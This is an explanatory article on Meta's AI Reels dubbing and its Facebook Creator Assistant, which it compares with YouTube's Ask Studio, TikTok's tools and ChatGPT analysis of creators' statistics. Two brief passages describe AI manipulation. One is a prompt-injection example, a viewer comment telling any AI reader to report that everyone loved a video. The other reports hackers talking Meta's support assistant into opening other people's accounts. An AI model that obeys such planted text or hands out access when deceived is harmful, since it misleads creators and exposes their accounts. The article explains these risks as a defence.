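How long people watch, and whether they watch more than they otherwise would, matters more to both Meta and creators. Suppose a woman in Pune watches Reels for 30 minutes a day, all by Marathi and Hindi speakers. Facebook then starts showing her dubs of American videos, and she spends six minutes a day on them. If her total rises to 31 minutes, the dubs have added only one minute. The other five came out of the time she spent watching Marathi and Hindi creators, who lost most of what the Americans gained.

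Li said in January that dubbing was "already driving incremental time spent on Instagram", but Meta has not claimed the same for Facebook. She did not give the size of the effect or say whether Meta had measured it in the usual way, by withholding the feature from a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. On the same call, she gave figures for other changes, crediting ranking and product improvements with a 7% lift in views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook, and recommendation improvements with a 20% lift in time spent on Threads, Meta's text-based app. The gain from dubbing may still have been small, or Meta may have preferred to keep it private.

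Total video time on Facebook rose by more than 8% in the first quarter, which Li described on the April call as the largest quarterly gain in four years. She brought up translation shortly afterwards, but Meta had also improved its ranking models and was recommending far more videos on the day they were published. Li attributed a 9% rise in Facebook video watch time in the United States and Canada to ranking alone. Translation may have contributed to the worldwide gain, but nobody outside Meta can separate its effect from that of the other changes.

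Creators have the same problem on a smaller scale. The breakdown by language might show that 4,000 of a translated Reel's 10,000 views were in Spanish, but some of those viewers speak English and would have watched the original. And if the recommendation system showed the Reel to Spanish speakers in place of some English speakers, the total might hardly have changed. To measure how many views translation adds, a creator would need to translate a random half of their Reels for a few months and compare the totals for the two halves. Meta simply advises creators to stay consistent, because an audience in a new language needs time to get to know them.

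### YouTube's stricter count

YouTube has a similar feature, automatic dubbing, but counts its audience differently. It extended the feature to hundreds of thousands of channels in December 2024, starting with educational and informational videos, and opened it to all creators in February 2026 with 27 languages. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in his annual letter of January 2026 that an average of more than 6 million people a day had watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video in December 2025.

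Meta's "hundreds of millions" a day, announced the same month, is at least 33 times as large as YouTube's figure. Much of the difference could come from YouTube's ten-minute threshold. A viewer would have to finish 20 dubbed 30-second Reels in a day to reach it, whereas one long YouTube video might be enough. The threshold excludes people who leave as soon as they hear the dub, so YouTube's figure is better evidence that viewers tolerate dubbing, but it also excludes people who happily watch for nine minutes. Without a Meta figure that uses a similar threshold, it is hard to say which company's dubs people watch more.

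In September 2025, YouTube also reported that creators who uploaded extra audio tracks got, on average, over 25% of their watch time from views in a language other than the video's main one. These creators supplied their own tracks, and many had presumably paid for professional dubbing because they already had fans abroad, so the figure is weak evidence of what an automatic dub would do for an ordinary creator. Like the Instagram breakdown, it also includes watch time from people who would otherwise have watched the original, perhaps with subtitles.

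### Evidence from outside video

Some of the clearest evidence that machine translation changes what people do comes from online shopping. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu studied eBay's 2014 introduction of a better translation system for Spanish-speaking customers in Latin America. To account for any general rise in exports, they compared the change in American sellers' exports to those countries with the change in exports to countries where eBay had not introduced the system. They estimated that translation increased exports on the platform by 10.9%.

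The eBay result supports Meta's argument that language keeps people away from things they would otherwise want, but it does not transfer directly to Reels. The eBay customers were searching for something to buy, and translation helped them find and understand it. Facebook users mostly watch what the recommendation system shows them. Their time is also limited, so an additional view may simply replace another, while an additional sale on eBay is more likely to be a net gain for the platform. The study also dealt with written text, so it doesn't show how people react to an imitated voice.

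### Complaints about quality and defaults

Three weeks after Instagram added German to its AI translations, News.at's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, confirmed that far more people in Reels were now speaking German and explained that AI was responsible. It called some of the results astonishingly realistic but said that the altered lips could also look strange. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehr Reels auf Deutsch* (2026), published in Germany on the same day, described a mixture of amazement and skepticism. It advised readers to look under the profile name for a label saying that AI had translated the video, which suggests that the label is easy to miss.

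In July, Hutchinson similarly thought the lip-sync could look "a little off" even when the basic meaning came through. These are journalists' reactions, not survey results, so they cannot show how common such feelings are among viewers.

Many complaints about dubbing on YouTube have concerned the default setting. Videos started in a synthetic voice even for people who understood the original language, and they had to switch the audio back each time. Some installed browser extensions to do it for them. In February 2026 YouTube added a setting that lets viewers list their preferred languages and hear videos in those languages undubbed. When it expanded dubbing in December 2024, the company had acknowledged that some translations would be wrong and that a dubbed voice would not always represent the speaker well. Creators can delete individual dubs or turn dubbing off for their whole channel.

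Meta offered viewers a comparable control earlier. Neowin's *Meta's translation feature now supports some of its largest Reels markets*, on the arrival of Hindi and Portuguese, reported that the menu for turning off translation also lets viewers choose a language to leave untranslated. A German who speaks good English can keep English Reels in English and still get Japanese ones dubbed. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI translation remakes Reels in your language* adds that viewers can opt out of lip-syncing. These controls address much of the complaint about defaults, at least for people who find them. They help less when viewers need the translation and get a poor one, because the alternative is a video they cannot understand.

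## AI assistants for creators on YouTube and TikTok before June 2026

Creators were already asking chatbots what to film next before Meta offered a chatbot of its own. Some used general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and YouTube had built an assistant into its creator dashboard.

### Giving ChatGPT the statistics

Digiday reported that two LinkedIn creators, Caperonis and April Little, had started using ChatGPT as a "social media analyst and consultant" to learn how to gain followers and engagement. It's hard to say how common this was. EMARKETER cites an April 2025 survey by URLgenius in which 59% of creators, mostly in North America, used AI at least occasionally to make content or run their business. The survey had only 121 respondents, so even if they were chosen at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 68%. Another survey that month, by the audio-AI company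 Wondercraft, found that chat tools such as ChatGPT and Claude were the most popular kind of AI tool, used by 38% of creators worldwide. Neither figure separates creators who use AI to analyze their statistics from those who only want help with a caption.

*Data Tracking & Iteration with ChatGPT*, a lesson on OpenAI's training site, teaches creators to export their statistics from YouTube, Instagram or another platform and upload them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can then chart trends, find the best posting times and calculate measures such as the engagement rate, which is usually likes, comments and shares divided by views.

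The chatbot sees only what is in the upload, and a missing column can reverse the answer. Suppose a cooking creator uploads the totals for two videos. The pasta video has 10,000 views and 550 engagements, a rate of 5.5%. The bread video has 2,000 views and 160 engagements, a rate of 8%. A chatbot could reasonably recommend more bread. Now split the views by audience:

| | Followers | Other viewers | Total |
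|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 550 of 10,000 (5.5%) |
| Bread | 144 of 1,600 (9%) | 16 of 400 (4%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) |

The pasta video did better with both groups. Its overall rate is lower only because most of its viewers were strangers, who respond less often. Creators can avoid this mistake by exporting the breakdown, but those who know to do that need the chatbot less.

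An upload also goes out of date, and it contains nothing about other channels. TubeLab's *How to Connect ChatGPT with YouTube Data* warns that any specific number ChatGPT gives about a channel is "either outdated or fabricated". That is probably too strong, since ChatGPT can look up public view counts on the web. TubeLab also has a commercial interest in the warning, because it sells a connection that gives ChatGPT data on more than 400,000 YouTube channels, including video transcripts and top comments. vidIQ's *AI for YouTube Growth* describes a competing app that works inside ChatGPT. These products help creators research other people's videos, but public data can't replace a creator's own dashboard, because a channel's retention graphs and earnings are private.

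### Ask Studio, YouTube's assistant

Ask Studio is a chatbot inside YouTube Studio, the dashboard where creators manage their videos, so it can use a creator's private statistics without the creator having to upload them. YouTube began testing it with selected creators in July 2025, according to Social Media Today. Aniket Mishra, a YouTube strategist, was the first to point out the test publicly, Gamble reported in *YouTube Is Testing an AI Creative Partner for Creators Called Ask Studio*.

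Ask Studio was officially announced on September 16, 2025, at the company's annual event for creators (Google, 2025). YouTube (2025) said it wanted the tool to become "a trusted companion that Creators turn to first". At first it worked only in English and for a limited group in the United States, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Introduces ‘Ask Studio’ AI For Channel Analytics*. By April 6, 2026, most creators worldwide could use it in a web browser, according to Hewson's newsletter article *Your New AI Partner Has Arrived*. It's unclear when the wider release happened, and YouTube's *Creator updates*, a log of new features, has no entry for Ask Studio.

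#### What it reads

Ask Studio runs on large language models, which are AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. According to Search Engine Journal, Ask Studio mainly analyzes a channel's comments, analytics and past video performance. Creators can also paste in a script or select an unpublished video. YouTube says the feedback on unpublished videos draws on "creative best practices" and the channel's past retention data.

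During the 2025 test, the tool could not use trends from across YouTube. By early June 2026, its help page described it as using information from the channel, YouTube and the web, according to a summary by Streamingmeme, a site that condenses other pages. Later, YouTube's American help page mentioned public information from YouTube, while the British page said the tool "only uses data from your channel and audience". The British text is probably out of date.

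YouTube says that Ask Studio never uses another channel's private data. Creators can therefore use it to find out where viewers stop watching their own videos, but not a specific competitor's.

#### What creators can ask

YouTube's *You bring the magic, we bring the tools* suggests questions for creators to try. Some are about numbers, such as a channel's growth in views, watch time and subscribers over the last 90 days, and creators can check the answers against the dashboard in a minute or two. Another is about the five most common themes in recent comments. That answer probably saves more time, but it's harder to check because creators would have to read the comments themselves.

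Other suggested questions require interpretation. One is a request to find the spikes and dips in a video's retention and identify which moments kept people watching. To answer it, Ask Studio has to match points on the retention graph with what was on screen at the time. Another is a request for five video ideas based on the channel's most successful topics of the last six months.

YouTube's starter guide, *Ask Studio*, tells creators to use the dashboard's labels, such as "Traffic Sources" or "New Viewers", to help the tool find the correct data. The advice implies that a vague question can return the wrong numbers. In the cooking example, Ask Studio could in principle separate followers from strangers, but a creator who asked only which video had the higher engagement rate might still get the answer "bread".

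#### Limits

Ask Studio isn't available to creators under 18, official artist channels, or channels made for children. When the tool lacks the information to answer, it may give general advice from YouTube's help pages or reply "I can't help with that". YouTube warns that the accuracy of answers varies but gives no error rate.

YouTube uses creators' conversations with its assistant to improve the product, and human reviewers may read them after YouTube has disconnected them from the creator's account. YouTube asks creators not to enter confidential information, which makes it harder to get advice on a sponsorship deal. In early June 2026, YouTube kept conversations for 45 days before deleting them. It has since shortened this to 30 days.

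By November 2026 Ask Studio also worked in YouTube's mobile app and handled support problems such as failed uploads. The help page included instructions to type "speak to an agent" to reach a person, but also an outdated statement further down that the tool would not connect creators to YouTube support.

#### How many creators use it

YouTube has published several large numbers that are easy to mistake for Ask Studio's audience, but the sources cited here give no figure for Ask Studio itself. In May 2026, YouTube's Neal Mohan told investors that 75 million viewers regularly used Ask, a separate tool for asking questions about a video. Ask had more than 140 million users in June, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. TheWrap's *More Than 1 Million YouTube Channels Used the Company’s AI Tools* reports on daily use of YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025, a broader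 category than Ask Studio.

The evidence that creators like the assistant is mostly anecdotal. Creators at the September 2025 event repeatedly praised it, according to TheWrap's *Why YouTube’s New AI Tools Are a Game Changer for Creators*, but few people had used it by then. In Alphabet's *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2026), Mohan told investors about a creator who loved it. He also said that it instantly produced insights that once took "days or weeks". That could be true of a channel with 50,000 unread comments, but it's less plausible for comparing the reach of short and long videos, which the dashboard already showed.

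#### The Inspiration tab

For creators who want ideas more than analysis, YouTube also has the Inspiration tab, which reached all countries in July 2025. It opens with nine video ideas based on the channel's data. Each comes with signs of how well it might do, including the audience's interest in the topic and related videos on topics the audience watched in the past 28 days. The tab gave creators some of the information about wider demand that Ask Studio lacked during its test.

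YouTube doesn't explain on its help page how it calculates these signals. They are also difficult to act on, because YouTube advises creators to treat high interest as a reason to make the video and low interest as "a chance to introduce a new topic".

### TikTok's tools for creators

TikTok focused on helping creators plan posts. In 2024 it launched Creator Search Insights, which shows creators what people are searching for in the app (Search Engine Land, *TikTok launches Search Insights to help creators identify trending topics*). Frequently searched topics are attractive to creators because people are already looking for videos about them.

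TikTok's AI Outline, launched on October 28, 2025, turns a topic into a video plan. According to *New AI-powered tools to make it easier to create and share* (TikTok, 2025), the creator types a prompt or picks a popular search, and the tool writes a title, hashtags, an opening hook and a six-part outline, all of which the creator can edit. It was first available to adults in the United States, Canada and some other markets. TikTok does not mention using the creator's own statistics, so two creators who pick the same search may well get similar outlines, even if one has an audience of nurses and the other of teenagers.

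TikTok released Smart Split on the same day. It cuts a video longer than a minute into several short vertical clips with captions, and the creator chooses which to post. It saves editing time but doesn't analyze how earlier posts performed.

TikTok's statistics pages now suggest trends related to a creator's existing posts, which is the closest TikTok comes to offering an analyst. According to Social Media Today, the pages show search trends, keywords, similar videos and demographic information, next to a "Create" button that is always present. Creators can browse these suggestions but apparently can't ask questions about them, as they can with Ask Studio.

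TikTok may also have had a chatbot for creators. In his 2025 article on Ask Studio, Gamble mentioned a TikTok tool called Creator Assistant, the name Meta later chose, and said it helped with content strategy, video performance and engagement. He didn't say what data it used, and TikTok's October announcement doesn't mention it, so it is unclear whether the tool could read a creator's statistics or only gave general advice.

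### TikTok's more capable tools for advertisers

TikTok offered advertisers considerably more. Its Symphony Assistant suggests ideas, writes scripts and analyzes successful ads. TikTok says it is for creators as well as brands, but its information comes from advertising, so it is more useful for a sponsored post than for a comedy sketch.

Ad Assistant goes further because it can read an advertiser's account. TikTok's *About the Ad Assistant*, updated in August 2025, gives "Why is my spend low?" as a question the assistant can diagnose, and says it can also compare results across periods. General guidance was available in 19 languages, but diagnosis and reports were only in English. TikTok says Ad Assistant can also pause weak ads or change how much the advertiser bids for space, on request.

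This kind of tool suits advertising because advertisers choose a budget, a bid and a target audience, and the software may be able to identify and change the setting that is causing low spending. A creator whose video got few views usually has no such setting to change.

### How the tools compared

| Tool, spring 2026 | Data it reads | Answers | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with uploaded statistics | Whatever the creator supplies, from any platform | Calculations, charts, advice | None on the creator's account |
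| Ask Studio | One YouTube channel's comments, statistics and videos, plus some public information | Summaries, comparisons, ideas, feedback on drafts | No publishing or editing |
| TikTok AI Outline | A prompt or a popular search | Title, hashtags, hook, six-part outline | None |
| TikTok Smart Split | One long video | Short captioned clips | Edits, but the creator chooses what to post |
| TikTok Ad Assistant | An advertiser's account and campaigns | Diagnoses and reports | Pauses ads and changes bids on request |

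Before June 2026, YouTube's Ask Studio was the main platform chatbot that could discuss a creator's own results. With Creator Assistant, Meta was catching up with YouTube more than inventing a new kind of product.

### Why platforms want creators to ask them

Platforms compete for creators because creators bring the audience. Mohan calls this a "flywheel" in which creators attract YouTube's 2 billion daily viewers, and those viewers bring in ad and subscription revenue. To compete, Facebook guarantees payments to newcomers, and TikTok has raised creators' share of subscription revenue to as much as 90% after fees. TikTok's basic share is 70%, and creators can earn up to 20 percentage points more if they have 10,000 followers and, in the past month, 100,000 views and at least three subscriber-only videos.

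A good assistant could help a platform keep creators without paying them every month. A creator who gets useful answers inside YouTube Studio has a reason to return there and to plan the next video for YouTube. YouTube also learns from the conversations what creators want to know and, sometimes, what they plan to make, which it would not learn if they asked ChatGPT.

An assistant can also influence what people make. The Verge's *YouTube is adding AI into more parts of content creation* said in 2025 that creators once had to learn a platform's preferences by trial and error, but some platforms now tell them what to post. It added that creators and platforms can both benefit, since both want people to spend more time watching. But their interests overlap only partly. A platform has little reason to build an assistant that recommends another app, even if a creator would earn more by putting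 her effort there.

### What a single-platform assistant misses

Many creators post the same video on several platforms, and comparing the results can help explain them. Suppose a woodworker posts a clip on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, and half the Facebook viewers leave within three seconds. If viewers left just as early on the other two apps, the opening is probably weak. If they stayed, the opening may be fine, and the more likely problem is the audience Facebook showed the clip to. An assistant that has only Facebook's data can't make this comparison.

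Ask Studio also can't help creators much with dividing their week between YouTube and TikTok, because it has no access to their TikTok earnings. If a long YouTube video takes eight hours and earns $120, it pays $15 an hour. A TikTok clip that takes one hour and earns $25 pays better, at least until the audience tires of such clips. Ask Studio might suggest a good way to improve the YouTube video, but it can't make the comparison needed to judge whether the video was worth making.

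A general chatbot can compare all three platforms if the creator exports the numbers from each, but the creator must check that the columns measure the same thing. Facebook's views include repeats, so comparing them with another app's count of individual viewers would make Facebook look better than it is.

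## The launch of Creator Assistant in June 2026

Meta announced Creator Assistant on June 3, 2026, and began releasing it to Facebook creators the same day. The Next Web's *Meta launches an AI assistant*, published on June 4, dates the announcement to Wednesday, which was June 3, and Social Media Today gives June 3 as the first day of the rollout. A post on Meta's creator blog, which has more practical advice than the press announcement, is dated June 4 and probably followed a day later.

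Creator Assistant is a chat tool in the dashboard where creators already check their statistics, which Facebook then called Professional Dashboard. At first Meta offered it only in the United States, Canada and India. Creators there could check whether they had it by opening the dashboard in Facebook's mobile app.

Meta told the press that the assistant gave "every creator" a partner, but on its blog it limited the release to "eligible creators" without defining eligibility. A US creator who couldn't find the assistant in June had no way to tell whether she was ineligible or just had to wait.

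Meta did not mention a price either. IT Brief India noted that Meta presented the assistant as part of the existing creator experience, which suggests that it is free. Meta also did not say which languages the assistant understands. That matters most in India, where many creators work in Hindi, Tamil or another Indian language.

### What creators could ask

Meta promoted the assistant mainly as a way to find out why posts succeed. Its first example question was why one Reel had outperformed the rest, and its second was how a creator's audience had changed over time. The dashboard already has most of the numbers for the audience question, but the creator has to find them and compare two periods by hand. Explaining why a Reel did well is much harder, and it's not obvious that any chatbot with this data can do it reliably.

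Net Influencer's *Meta Launches AI Creator Assistant on Facebook* gives two more sample questions, "When should I post?" and "What are people saying in my comments?" The assistant may save the most time on the second, because charts don't summarize text and few people want to read hundreds of comments to find a recurring question. Meta doesn't say whether the assistant analyzes every comment or only some.

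According to iPhone in Canada's *Facebook Expands AI Tools for Creators* (2026), Creator Assistant bases its advice on posting times on followers' activity. If so, the advice is only a partial guide for Reels, since most people who see a Reel don't follow its creator. For example, a mechanic whose followers are mostly in Toronto may get most of her views from strangers in other time zones.

Creators can also ask how close they are to qualifying for monetization. This is easy to answer when the requirement is a number. Subscriptions, for example, can require 10,000 followers, which a creator who has 8,200 and gains 150 a week will reach in 12 weeks. It's harder to answer for the invite-only Facebook Content Monetization program, whose requirements are unclear. Meta doesn't say which of its programs the assistant covers.

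The assistant bases new ideas on what is popular across Facebook, including trending audio, cultural moments and successful styles of video. Meta's launch graphic included the prompt "Show me what's trending in my niche". Creators who upload their own statistics to ChatGPT don't get this information about the rest of Facebook.

Some early coverage described features that Meta had not announced. iPhone in Canada wrote that the assistant could draft captions and replies to comments, neither of which Meta mentioned in its launch posts. *Meta updates creator assistant chatbot* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that Meta had since added drafted replies. Social Media Today wrote that the June version also helped with Instagram, although Meta wrote only about creators' presence on Facebook. The June version could offer explanations and suggestions, and Meta said that features to help creators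 "take action" would come over the following months.

### Attached posts and remembered goals

Meta advises creators to attach a post to their question so that the assistant can "pull in real numbers" from it. The attachment identifies the exact post. Without it, a creator who has made six videos about bicycle chains and asks about "my chain video" could get accurate statistics for the wrong one. Meta's advice suggests that answers without an attachment may be more general, although the company says the assistant always has information about a creator's audience and top posts.

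Meta says the assistant also learns over time whether a creator wants a larger audience, more engagement or more income, and adjusts its advice accordingly. These goals can conflict. A nine-second video might attract new followers but earn nothing, because Facebook pays only for videos of at least ten seconds. The assistant might suggest making more videos of that length to a creator who wants a larger audience, but it should suggest longer ones to a creator who wants more income.

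It's unclear how the assistant learns a creator's goal. Meta writes that it does so "with each interaction", which suggests it infers the goal from conversations instead of asking the creator to choose from a list. If so, a creator who asks several questions about pay out of curiosity might get advice on earning more when she mainly wants to reach people. Meta encourages creators to tell the assistant when a suggestion doesn't suit them, but doesn't mention a page where they can see or correct what the assistant has recorded.

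### A session from question to next post

The example below follows a fictional bicycle mechanic who posts about three Reels a week. The questions come from Meta's launch material, but her figures and the assistant's answers are invented.

She attaches a 24-second Reel about a squeaking chain, which has 42,000 views, and asks "what made that Reel work better than the others?" The assistant replies that her other Reels from the past 30 days averaged 6,000 views, and that 70% of the chain Reel's views lasted more than three seconds, compared with 45% for the others. It adds that the chain Reel opens with the squeak, while most of the others open with her introducing herself.

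Next she types "give me a few variations on that idea". The assistant suggests opening each video with a different noise: a clicking pedal, a grinding gear or a squealing brake. She picks the brake and asks when to post. The assistant recommends Thursday at 7 p.m., when her followers are most active.

Meta suggests that creators come back after posting to ask how the new post did and what to try differently. On Sunday the mechanic asks about her brake Reel, which has 9,000 views. According to the assistant, that is 50% above her usual figure, but many viewers left at the twelfth second, when she began to explain brake pads. It suggests showing the repair first.

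The mechanic could check every number in this session against her dashboard within a few minutes, but she couldn't check the claim that the squeak held people's attention, and her next three videos would depend on it. To make that claim, the assistant would also need to know what happens in the first seconds of each video. Meta says the assistant's advice reflects a creator's "content style", but doesn't say whether it analyzes pictures and sound or works only from statistics, captions and comments.

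### How a chatbot of this kind generally works

Meta has not published Creator Assistant's design. The following describes how developers commonly build chatbots that answer questions from private data, and Creator Assistant may differ in any detail.

When the mechanic asks which of her Reels did best this month, the app sends her question to a large language model, along with the developer's instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation and any saved notes about her. The model has to look up her private statistics because its training would not normally include them.

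To get an account's figures, the model writes a request in a fixed format. It might request the views and average watch time of every Reel from certain dates, with the most viewed first. Ordinary software then checks which account the user is allowed to see, fetches the figures and passes them back to the model. People often call this step retrieval. Developers may also have ordinary software calculate the averages, because a language model can make arithmetic mistakes.

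The model then writes an answer using the retrieved figures. If the mechanic asks a follow-up question about "that Reel", the app resends the earlier messages with the new one so the model can identify the Reel she means. This is why a chatbot can seem to remember a conversation even though the model has not changed.

The assistant must store any preferences it uses beyond a single conversation. The software might save a short note, such as "wants to earn more from Reels", and add it to the next conversation. Meta says its assistant "gets smarter over time", but a growing file of notes could produce that effect without any change in the model's ability to analyze a video.

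Mistakes can happen at each of these steps. If the mechanic asks about "this month" on June 4, the model might retrieve data for the first four days of June or for the past 30 days. The shorter period might include two Reels and the longer one 13, with a different top Reel in each. Both answers would be correct for their dates, and the mechanic would notice the problem only if the assistant stated which dates it had used.

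A language model can also fill gaps in the data with invented claims. If the software returns no retention data for a video, a careful system will report that they are missing, but a language model may write a plausible sentence about viewers losing interest. Engadget's *Meta's latest AI tool gives creators a 'brainstorming partner'* raised this problem at the launch, comparing chatbots' confidence to that of a used car salesperson. Retrieval makes such inventions less likely by giving the model real figures, but it doesn't prevent them, especially when a user asks for a reason and the data contain only results.

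Comments bring a further difficulty because strangers write them. A viewer could post a comment instructing any AI that reads it to report that everyone loved the video. Developers call this prompt injection and try to make their models ignore such text, with imperfect success. If an assistant only answers questions, the likely harm is a misleading summary, but the harm could be worse if it also posts replies.

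### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has not named the language model the assistant uses, so outsiders can't use published tests of that model to estimate how well it handles statistics or Indian languages. They would also need to know how often the assistant retrieves the wrong data.

Meta hasn't given an error rate either. In its launch posts, it advises creators to treat suggestions as a starting point and use their own judgment, but does not directly warn that answers may be wrong. Meta (2025) is more explicit in a notice about the AI chats that businesses use to answer customers, warning that some answers may be inaccurate and that following the AI's guidance does not guarantee any outcome. As of December 2026, Meta does not appear to have published a similar help page for Creator Assistant, whereas YouTube has one for Ask Studio.

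Another open question is whether the assistant has access to the predictions that the recommendation system uses to rank a creator's posts. If it does, it could tell the mechanic that Facebook had predicted that people who watch cycling videos would finish her chain Reel, and had shown it to far more of them than usual. Otherwise, its explanation would be a guess based on the results, like hers.

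The assistant's use of Facebook-wide trends doesn't show whether it has access to ranking data. A list of popular songs shows what many people are watching, but not why the system chose a particular Reel for a particular viewer. Meta also has a reason to keep ranking data out of a chatbot, because spammers could ask it the same questions as honest creators.

At launch, Meta's only evidence that the assistant helped creators was one sentence on its creator blog. Meta wrote that creators were seeing "real change in performance" when they posted, asked the assistant to analyze the results and refined their next post. It presumably meant an improvement, but it did not say how many creators had seen one, how large it was or whether similar creators without the assistant had seen one too.

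### What happens to the chats

Creator Assistant uses a creator's audience data, engagement trends and posts, all of which Meta already holds. Conversations with the assistant can also give Meta new information that isn't in the dashboard, such as the creator's plans for next month, the name of a possible sponsor or a worry about falling income.

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalize the posts, Reels and ads they see. The change took effect on December 16, 2025. Meta gave the example that someone who chats with the Meta AI chatbot about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

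Whether this covers Creator Assistant depends on what Meta means by "AI at Meta". In the privacy policy that took effect the same day, available from the policy archive ConductAtlas, Meta applies the term to its generative AI features and experiences across all its products, and lists interactions with them among the information it uses to choose ads. Creator Assistant is a generative AI feature on Facebook, so the definition appears to include it.

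Meta has not confirmed this. Meta's page about its generative AI gives the Meta AI chatbot and AI Creative Tools as examples, and Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* adds Vibes and the AI features on Ray-Ban smart glasses. Creator Assistant did not exist when that policy took effect, and Meta's launch posts don't discuss ads. Still, without a stated exception, creators would be wise to assume that asking how to light a kitchen for a cooking video could lead to ads for lamps.

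Meta says it does not choose ads based on conversations with Meta AI about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. But its privacy policy allows it to use such information to personalize features and recommendations. If a creator talks to Meta AI about her videos on living with diabetes, those chats should not lead to ads for glucose monitors, but she may see more Reels about diabetes. These rules concern what she sees as a user, and Meta doesn't say that conversations with its AI affect how widely Facebook distributes her own posts.

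Users can adjust their ads and feeds but can't opt out of this use of their AI conversations, according to Fortune (2025). The change did not initially apply in Britain, South Korea or the European Union. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* lists the same three exceptions and says that Meta applied the change elsewhere with no opt-out. None of the three countries where Creator Assistant first launched is covered by these exceptions. In late October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy and suspend the practice.

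Meta uses people's interactions with its AI for more than advertising. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Meta collects people's prompts, the responses they receive, the actions they request and their feedback. Meta can use all of this to develop its AI and, in some circumstances, share it with law enforcement. A Meta page on training data confirms that the company uses people's interactions with its AI features to improve those features.

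Employees or contractors may also read some conversations. Meta said in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it used both automated technology and people to review interactions with its AI. Its December 2025 policy describes manual review more generally and requires reviewers, who work for Meta or a service provider, to meet privacy and security standards. Meta doesn't say how often anyone reads chats from Creator Assistant. The possibility of human review is a reason to keep the details of an unsigned sponsorship deal out of the conversation.

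On June 9, 2026, after the launch, Meta announced that it would use more of the information it receives from outside businesses, such as people's purchases, to personalize its AI's answers. It also removed a control that let users disconnect this information from their accounts, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses*. It's unclear whether these changes apply to Creator Assistant, where a creator's shopping history would have little obvious use.

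The next version of Meta's privacy policy took effect on July 23, and most of the edits were matters of wording, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta Privacy Policy* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Capabilities and AI Personalization* (2026) quotes Meta's new description of AI features that "perform actions" and notes that the policy gives no retention period for AI interactions.

Engadget also raised a security concern. Meta had recently released an AI support assistant to help people recover their accounts, and hackers reportedly got into other people's accounts by asking it. The affected accounts included those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Engadget said Creator Assistant would "likely" need full access to a creator's account too.

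The June version may be less dangerous than a support tool that restores access to accounts, which can let in the wrong person if somebody deceives it. A tool that explains statistics needs permission to read them, but not to change a password. If Meta gave the assistant only permission to read, an attacker who fooled it might learn a creator's earnings but could not take over the account. Meta has not said which permissions the assistant has, and they will matter more as it gains the ability to act.

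### Why Britain and the European Union were not in the first release

Meta gave no reason for starting in the United States, Canada and India, and did not mention Britain or the European Union in either launch post. The marketing agency TechWyse offered an explanation in *Meta Launches AI Creator Assistant on Facebook With Expanded Reels Translation Languages*. It noted that Meta AI reached the European Union only in March 2025, with limited features, after months of friction with the Irish Data Protection Commission, which regulates Meta's use of personal data there. TechWyse thought Creator Assistant would probably face a similar delay.

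The explanation is plausible because Creator Assistant processes creators' data and viewers' comments, and Meta had already left Britain and the European Union out of its plan to use AI chats for ads. That exclusion shows that Meta treats the two regions differently from others on privacy, but it doesn't establish why Creator Assistant, a separate product, started elsewhere.

An ordinary staged release would also explain the choice of launch countries. Meta left out nearly every country in June, including Mexico, Japan and Australia, so European privacy law can't account for most of the exclusions. Creator Fast Track had also started in the United States and Canada. Meta may have added India to the first group this time because it is a large market for Reels. Without a statement from Meta, it's unclear how much the law contributed to the delay in Europe.

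## Whether the assistant can tell why a Reel did well

At launch, Meta promised that Creator Assistant would help creators understand why their posts succeed. Its announcement called this one of the hardest questions creators face, and The Next Web described the assistant as a tool that "explains what works and why". Its ability to do this depends partly on the language model and partly on whether a creator's statistics contain enough information to explain a post's success.

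### Description, correlation and cause

Suppose the fictional bicycle mechanic asks why her Reel about a squeaking chain drew 42,000 views. The assistant might reply that 70% of the views lasted more than three seconds. That reply describes the Reel's performance using only the dashboard's records, and she can check it herself.

The assistant might also point out that her Reels get more views when they open with a noise. This is a correlation, and the software needs the results of many Reels and a record of what happens in each to find it.

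The causal claim "It did well because it opened with the squeak" means that the same Reel, shown to the same people at the same time, would have done worse with a different opening. Nobody has figures for that other version because she never posted it. She can't estimate how it would have done from her dashboard, which offers neither an experiment that randomly assigns viewers to each opening nor enough information about the other differences between her Reels to rule out other explanations.

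Even the direction of cause and effect can be unclear. Reels with many comments usually have many views, partly because comments can widen a post's distribution and partly because bigger audiences write more comments. This pattern alone doesn't show that ending each Reel with a question would bring more viewers, though it might be good advice.

### Thirty Reels and one hit

Suppose a creator has posted 30 Reels, 12 in the evening and 18 in the morning, and asks when to post. The evening Reels averaged 9,000 views and the morning ones 6,000, but the evening average is higher only because one Reel had 60,000 views. The other 11 evening Reels averaged about 4,400.

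| | Reels | Total views | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 12 | 108,000 | 9,000 |
| Evening without the hit | 11 | 48,000 | about 4,400 |
| Morning | 18 | 108,000 | 6,000 |

Without the hit video, the evening average is 27% below the morning average, and the advice would be to post in the morning instead. Both calculations are correct, but an assistant that reports only the averages would recommend evenings because of a single video.

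Leaving out the hit can also mislead, because those 60,000 views were real. If evenings produce more hits, a creator might sensibly post then, even if an ordinary Reel does worse. But one hit is very little evidence that they do. If the hour made no difference, a single hit among the 30 Reels would still have had a 40% chance of being one of the 12 posted in the evening. With three hits, the chance of all of them being evening Reels by luck would have been only about 5%.

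A careful assistant would also report the median, the middle value when the Reels are ranked by views, because a single hit barely changes it. It would tell the creator that 30 Reels are too few to settle the question.

### Cooking in the evening

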